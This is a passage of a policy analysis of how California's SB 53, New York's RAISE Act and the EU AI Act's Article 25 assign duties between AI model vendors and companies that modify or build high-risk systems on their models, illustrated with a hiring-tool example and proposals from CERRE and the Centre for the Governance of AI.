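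The condition therefore excludes a start-up that has raised billions from investors and trained a very large model but sold little so far. Large companies from other industries can meet it, because the revenue can come from any source. A supermarket chain that fine-tuned an open-weight frontier model would easily pass the revenue test, and would fall outside the law only because of the words "the person has used".

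California's law is based on the assumption that the companies able to pay for enormous training runs are the ones that create catastrophic risk and have the staff to manage it. That is a fair description of the original developers, and relying on it exempts thousands of companies that fine-tune their models. But the law has the same weakness as the EU test, because a little training can make a model dangerous. A company could publish a dangerous version of an open-weight frontier model without having to produce a report, while the original developer's published framework would describe a model that behaves differently.

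The legislature acknowledged part of the problem, finding that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must advise each year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether to update the definitions. It could propose a duty for anyone who knowingly removes safeguards from a frontier model, regardless of how much compute they use.

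### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it appears to use the same rule as California, with a cumulative count, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and the $500 million revenue condition. If so, the company that adds 1% would be in the same position in both states.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set thresholds of more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in compute costs, and it had no clause adding later fine-tuning to the original training. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it closer to California's law.

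That earlier bill covered two situations that SB 53 does not clearly reach. It applied to a smaller model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. It also passed the developer's duties to any company that acquired all the intellectual property rights in a frontier model, even if the company did not change the model or put its name on it.

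## What the new provider needs from the original one, and who can control the risk

In Colorado, a vendor remains a developer after a customer puts its own logo on the vendor's hiring system. The EU's AI Act instead releases the vendor from the provider's duties but requires it to help the new provider. For example, a retailer that extends its hiring system to promotions after 2 December 2027 will have to certify the whole system, but the vendor holds the training records, old test results and list of known faults that the retailer will need. Article 25(2) to (4) sets out what the retailer can ask for.

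### Who has to help whom

Paragraph 2 applies when a company becomes the provider of an existing system by renaming it, substantially modifying it or giving it a high-risk purpose. The initial provider is then no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must "closely cooperate" with the new one. It must supply the necessary information, the technical access that the new provider can reasonably expect, and other help with compliance, especially with the conformity assessment.

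Paragraph 4 applies to a company that builds its own high-risk system from other companies' parts. The company and each supplier of an AI system, AI model, tool, service, component or process must specify in a written agreement the information, access and help the company needs to comply with the Act. Because the duty binds both sides, a firm that builds a hiring tool on a vendor's model without such an agreement is itself in breach.

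Suppliers that offer tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, so the volunteers behind a free program that extracts text from PDF files owe the hiring firm nothing. General-purpose models are not exempt, even if their weights are open. Read literally, the rule would require the developer of a model that anyone can download to have a written agreement with every company that builds a high-risk system on it, although the developer does not know who those companies are.

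Under paragraph 3, which covers manufacturers, a lift maker that sells a lift with a high-risk AI safety component under its own name is the component's provider, even if another company wrote the software. The paragraph gives the lift maker no right to information from that company, so the lift maker would need a paragraph 4 agreement to get it.

### What changed in July 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) rewrote paragraph 2 and the first part of paragraph 4 and added a fine.

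| Subject | 2024 text | Text since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's help under paragraph 2 | Information, technical access and other assistance, in general terms | The same, plus three named items |
| Vendor that has ruled out high-risk use | Need not hand over documentation | Need not cooperate or hand over documentation |
| Suppliers that paragraph 4 names | AI systems, tools, services, components, processes | The same, plus AI models |
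| Breach of paragraph 2 or 4 | Not on the Act's list of breaches with a set maximum fine | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

During the negotiations, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* described a provisional deal among Parliament officials to extend the cooperation duties to general-purpose model providers and make breaches punishable, and the final text does both. None of the Regulation's 47 recitals explains the changes to Article 25, so companies have only the article's wording to rely on until the Commission publishes its guidelines.

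The three items that the vendor must now supply, "where relevant", are less generous than they first look:

- Technical documentation "sufficient to assess compliance" with the provider's duties. The vendor of a general assistant has never had to write a high-risk technical file. "Sufficient" suggests that it might have to write new documents and not just send the ones it has, but the text doesn't settle this.
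- Known limitations and failure modes. A vendor that has never tested its assistant on CVs has little to report, and this item gives it no reason to start testing.
- Targeted technical access, including for testing and validation. For a hosted model, this could mean a fixed version to test, a higher limit on the number of requests, or the relevant logs. It is unlikely to mean a copy of the weights.

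The new fine applies to "providers and operators". The Act defines operators as providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. The developer of a general-purpose model is a provider, so an authority can fine it. A company that only sells labelled CVs as training data is none of these. It has a duty under paragraph 4, but apparently an authority cannot fine it for breaching that duty, and the hiring firm could only sue it under their contract.

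### Gaps in the handover

As CERRE points out, the Act does not seem to oblige a customer to tell the vendor that it has modified the system or changed its purpose. The customer, as the new provider, must register its system in the EU database, but the vendor would have to look for it there. The vendor may therefore learn that it is no longer the provider only when the customer asks it for documents. If the customer hasn't realised that it is now the provider, it won't ask, and each company will think the other is responsible. CERRE doubts that a vendor with many API customers could monitor all their uses. Even a vendor with few customers may see little of what they do.

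The vendor's right to refuse help is also unclear. A vendor can refuse only if it has clearly stated that its system "is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". This wording suits a general assistant, but the vendor of the retailer's hiring system could not rely on it because that system was high-risk from the start. For assistants, CERRE wants guidance on where vendors must state the restriction and whether they must back it up with technical safeguards. It would help if the answer matched the standard for excluding high-risk uses in paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft classification guidelines, so that vendors could use the same wording for both.

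The exemption opens with "This paragraph shall not apply", which, read literally, also cancels the sentence that ends the vendor's role as provider. That effect is probably unintended, because the rest of the exemption mentions only cooperation and documentation.

A firm that builds an applicant-ranking tool around an assistant may fall under both paragraphs 2 and 4, because it has given the assistant a new purpose and made it part of its own tool. Paragraph 4 has no exemption for vendors that rule out high-risk use. CERRE considers it unclear whether a vendor that has validly done so under paragraph 2 must still make an agreement under paragraph 4.

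In the think tank's companion paper, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) proposes that paragraph 4 should bind only suppliers with a direct contract that concerns the high-risk system. Suppliers could exclude high-risk uses in their terms, but the exclusion would not count if their marketing or other conduct showed that they knew of the use and accepted it.

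The Act does not provide that rule, though it would be workable. The July amendments widened the exemption in paragraph 2 and left paragraph 4 without one, which suggests that suppliers cannot opt out. It would still be harsh to fine a vendor for having no agreement about a use it had forbidden, and an authority would more naturally pursue the firm that ignored the ban. The proposal also has a drawback, because if every large model developer excluded high-risk uses in its standard terms and kept its marketing consistent, nobody could build a hiring tool on their models without breaching those terms. Microsoft, which supported the CERRE series, supplies such products and would benefit from an easy way to opt out.

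The protection of trade secrets also has a gap. In Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, Article 25(5) protects trade secrets and confidential business information in connection with paragraphs 2 and 3. Paragraph 4 involves an exchange of information and paragraph 3 doesn't, so the reference to paragraph 3 looks like a numbering mistake that the 2026 amendments failed to correct. Recital 88 says that component suppliers should not have to compromise their trade secrets, but a recital alone cannot fill a gap in an article. A vendor that withheld its test results would rely on the recital and general trade secret law.

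### Suppliers behind the supplier

Suppose the hiring tool runs on Microsoft's Copilot, which uses OpenAI's GPT models. The hiring firm has a contract with Microsoft but not with OpenAI. Paragraph 4 mentions only agreements between the high-risk provider and its suppliers, which could mean that the firm needs one with each supplier. The paragraph is even harder to apply to an agent that calls a search engine while running, because the search company may not know that its results are feeding a hiring decision.

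Schnurr recommends passing information along the existing contracts, so the firm would ask Microsoft, and Microsoft would ask OpenAI. This would spare a small firm from tracing and contacting a dozen companies. He finds some support in Recital 88, which refers to parts "incorporated by the provider into the AI system" (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 88 Written agreement on the provision of information*). However, the Act barely addresses what Microsoft could demand from OpenAI for this purpose, so the firm would get only as much information as the weakest contract in the chain allowed. Schnurr asks the regulators for guidance on this.

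### What to put in the agreement

Vendors' standard terms tend to protect the vendor. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites OpenAI's 2023 business terms as an example of a developer disclaiming liability for customers' modifications. It adds that a contract can include an indemnity, a promise by either side to cover the other's losses. Such clauses determine who ultimately pays. According to Schnurr, the duty to cooperate under paragraph 4 is mandatory for any supplier within its scope, so the parties can agree on how the supplier helps but cannot waive the duty.

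Schnurr proposes sorting information by sensitivity. A vendor can publish general facts, such as what a model is for and which version the description covers. It can share test methods and performance figures confidentially with each customer. Highly sensitive material, such as security weaknesses or data sources, could go to an independent expert who checks it and reports the result to the customer. Schnurr also suggests sending such material to the authorities instead of the customer, but he notes that paragraph 4 currently gives no legal basis for this.

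Some information the vendor must send without waiting for a question, because the customer cannot ask about an update it has never heard of. Other information only makes sense on request, for example when the customer is investigating a suspicious ranking. A hiring firm negotiating with the vendor of a hosted model would want at least these terms:

- a fixed version of the model, and enough notice of its replacement to repeat the firm's tests;
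- the vendor's results from testing for bias and errors, and its known weaknesses;
- an answer on whether the vendor keeps logs of the firm's requests, and access to them if the firm suspects a fault;
- a warning if the same model causes a serious incident in another customer's product;
- a named contact and a deadline for replies.

The vendor can reasonably ask the firm to report any new use, and one contract clause to that effect would close the notification gap. It can also reasonably refuse requests that go beyond a specific duty under the Act. Schnurr fears that suppliers with many customers could otherwise face a large number of speculative questions that delay the legitimate ones. He suggests that the more a part influences the risks of the finished system, the more a customer should be entitled to ask of its supplier. By that measure, the developer of the language model that does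 the ranking owes far more than the company that hosts the firm's website.

The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements, and CERRE called for them in June 2026. They would help small firms most, because a firm with no bargaining power could at least point to an official template.

### The party that can prevent harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed a test for allocations of this kind. He argued that accident law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and accident prevention. One way is to make the party that could have avoided an accident most cheaply bear its cost, which gives that party a reason to act. If it is unclear who that is, the law should choose the party best able to shift the cost by contract to whoever can prevent the harm.

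Suppose 500 firms have built hiring tools on a hosted model that marks down CVs with career breaks. Each firm could find and correct the fault in its own tool for €5,000, or €2.5 million across all 500. The vendor could correct the model once for €200,000, which is cheaper overall whenever more than 40 firms share the fault.

Suppose one firm's prompt tells the model to prefer applicants who live near the shop, and this disadvantages people from poorer districts. The firm can easily delete the line. The vendor would have to read 500 customers' prompts to find it, and might have no right to do so.

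Calabresi was writing about who pays after an accident, where the company that has to pay can decide which precautions are worth the money. Article 16 of the AI Act prescribes the precautions in advance, and the provider must carry out all of them, even those another company could do much more cheaply. Making the wrong company responsible therefore costs more under the Act than under accident law, unless the companies correct it by contract.

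### A hiring tool on a hosted model, duty by duty

The table applies the test to a software firm with 20 employees that sells employers a tool for ranking applicants. The firm uses the underlying model through the vendor's API. The right-hand column draws mainly on Schnurr's lists of what suppliers may need to share.

| Provider's duty | What the firm can do itself | What depends on the vendor |
|---|---|---|
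| Risk management (Article 9) | Work out how a ranking could harm applicants, including through careless recruiters | Risks the vendor found in the model, and the safeguards it built in |
| Data (Article 10) | Choose and check the test CVs, and any data for fine-tuning | Content, gaps and bias checks of the original training data |
| Logs (Articles 12 and 19) | Record each request, answer, time and model version | Logs on the vendor's servers |
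| Human oversight (Article 14) | Design the screens, show reasons, let recruiters overrule the ranking | Very little |
| Accuracy and security (Article 15) | Measure errors on real types of applicant, group by group | Causes of errors inside the model, security weaknesses, corrected versions |
| Monitoring (Article 72) | Compare results from month to month | Notice of model changes and newly found faults |
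| Serious incidents (Article 73) | Report them and investigate its own tool | Whether other customers had the same fault |

The firm can clearly reduce risk through human oversight and testing on applicants at a lower cost than the vendor can, because the vendor doesn't know which jobs the employers advertise or how much time recruiters spend on each candidate. Schnurr agrees that a provider can in principle test the finished system without the vendor, although the vendor's results would help it find the causes of a fault.

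Even the firm's own tests can be difficult with a hosted model. To find out whether the tool disadvantages an ethnic minority, the firm may need to know which test applicants belong to it. Article 4a, which the European Union added in 2026, lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data like this to detect and correct bias if other data would not be enough. One condition is that no other party receives or can access the data. The firm would therefore have to keep the ethnicity labels on its own computers, send the vendor only the CVs, and match the scores to the labels afterwards. This may still not meet the condition if a CV mentions a church or a disability. The article also does not specify whether a vendor that only processes data on the firm's behalf counts as another party.

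The firm might need less information about training data than the table suggests. Under Article 10(6), if a system does not use "techniques involving the training of AI models", only its test data have to meet the Act's quality criteria. A firm that only writes prompts trains nothing, so it could claim this exception. An authority could reply that the tool contains a trained model, even if another company trained it. The question matters because developers closely guard the details of their training data. A 20-person firm could also do little with a description of trillions of words, and would learn more by testing the rankings.

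The firm will find the vendor's control over model changes the hardest to replace. If the vendor updates the model, the firm's tool changes too, and the firm's test results are for the old version. The definition of a substantial modification doesn't specify who must make the change, so the vendor's update could mean the firm needs a new conformity assessment if its original one did not plan for new model versions.

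The firm also depends on its paragraph 4 agreement for the vendor's help in investigating serious incidents, because Article 73 does not oblige the vendor to assist. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so systematic discrimination by the tool would qualify. The firm sees only its own customers' complaints, while the vendor might hear about the same problem from 20 firms.

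The 2026 amendments make the paperwork somewhat easier for such a firm, but the technical documentation still requires facts that the firm doesn't have. Small companies and small mid-caps may use a simplified technical documentation form, which the Commission has to produce, and their quality management systems may be proportionate to their size.

### Three ways to regulate companies that change models

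Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI similarly argue that the company that modifies a model may lack the access and information to see which risks it has created, while the original developer can't predict every modification. They focus mainly on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and they leave out companies that use a model unchanged for a specific purpose, but their reasoning about what each company knows also applies to hiring tools.

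They compare three policies:

| Policy | Main advantages | Main disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate the modifiers | Authorities can act directly against a dangerous change, and modifiers know what their duties are | Thousands of varied companies to supervise, heavy costs for small ones, and duties that some cannot carry out |
| Make original developers reduce the risk of modifications | Few companies to supervise, and many already monitor customers or restrict fine-tuning | Developers may ban useful changes or watch customers too closely, and much of it is impractical for open models |
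| Pass no new rules, but clarify liability law or issue voluntary guidance | Cheap and flexible, and liability law covers risks nobody foresaw | Authorities cannot step in, victims struggle to prove fault, and companies may ignore guidance |

Their evidence that modifiers matter comes largely from technical studies. They cite one in which most techniques for improving a finished model raised its test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They also cite work in which ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data accidentally weakened a model's safeguards. They concede that confirmed cases of real harm from modified models are surprisingly scarce, perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm.

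They therefore recommend starting with guidance for both developers and modifiers. When governments regulate the original developers, the rules should require them to anticipate modifications. Modifiers should have legal duties only if harm continues despite these measures, and only for changes to a model that is already regulated. Even then, the duties should apply only to a modifier that knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards, or that has further reason to believe it created an unacceptable risk, for instance because the developer warned against the change or because the modifier used a lot of compute. Such a modifier would have to register and show either that the risk is acceptable or that it has dealt with it.

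Unlike the Commission's one-third test, this would cover a company that removed a powerful model's safeguards with very little compute. Williams and colleagues also suggest a lower compute threshold, initially perhaps 10% of the one that brings a model under regulation. For models with systemic risk in the EU, that would be 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the Commission's fixed threshold.

The word "knowingly" is the weakness, because a modifier that weakens the safeguards by accident and never tests the result has no duties unless something else gives it reason to suspect a danger. Colorado's 2024 law had the same problem with companies that did not look for discrimination. Requiring a short standard test after any fine-tuning of a regulated model would be one way around this, but it would again impose duties on many of the companies that the researchers want to leave alone.

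### The case for one responsible provider

Someone has to assess the finished product, because whether a hiring tool ranks candidates fairly depends on the model, the prompt, the job and the recruiters together. A company responsible for only one of these cannot certify the whole. In CERRE's hospital example, four vendors could each say they had followed the rules while patients received worse care. An authority that receives a complaint about a hiring tool also needs one company that must explain the tool and can withdraw it.

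The hiring firm, like the staffing firm that rebrands a vendor's system, at least chooses its vendor, and it can pass the cost of checking on to employers. If enough firms rejected models whose developers won't document them, developers that cooperate would win their business. Calabresi's advice for unclear cases also gives some support for making the firm responsible, since the firm can buy the help it needs through its existing contract with the vendor.

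Making the vendor fully responsible as well would affect far more than hiring, because a developer could hardly test one model for every use in Annex III. Schnurr warns that even uncertain duties to share information could lead suppliers to withhold their products from high-risk fields such as medicine, where AI could do a lot of good.

### The case for duties on both

A firm with 20 employees has no more bargaining power than the staffing firm, so it will guess at what the developer won't disclose, or leave the market to bigger companies. Fining it for a fault in the model doesn't correct the model, so the other 499 firms will still have the same fault. The vendor may well be the best briber in Calabresi's sense, because it writes the terms for all its customers at once and can raise its price slightly to pay for better testing.

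Engler and Renda, researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, criticised the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act on similar grounds. They objected that it assumed a linear process in which one company puts a system on the market and answers for it, and they described seven arrangements found in practice. The final Act partly addressed their objection. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 85* gives the aim of cooperation by providers of general-purpose systems as "a fair sharing of responsibilities along the AI value chain". The court rulings on joint control under the GDPR, which assign duties stage by stage, suggest that the law can divide responsibility and still leave people someone to sue.

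CERRE (2025) argued that with AI agents, much of the risk shifts to deployment decisions, which the customer makes. If so, the customer's share of the duties should grow as it gives an agent more access and freedom. Even then, only the vendor could correct the model that plans the agent's actions.

The amended Act combines the two approaches. One provider answers for the whole system, and from December 2027 a vendor that refuses to help can be fined. This should work fairly well for information that exists when the parties sign, such as test results and known faults, but it works less well for later events. Parliament and Council left notice of model changes off the list in paragraph 2, and under paragraph 4 a small firm will get such notice only if it can negotiate it.

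A better rule would require suppliers of hosted models to give any customer that has declared a high-risk use 60 days' notice before replacing a model, except for urgent security fixes. The supplier would have to pay to keep the old version running for those 60 days, but only for customers that had declared such a use. The rule would also give customers a reason to tell the supplier how they use its product.
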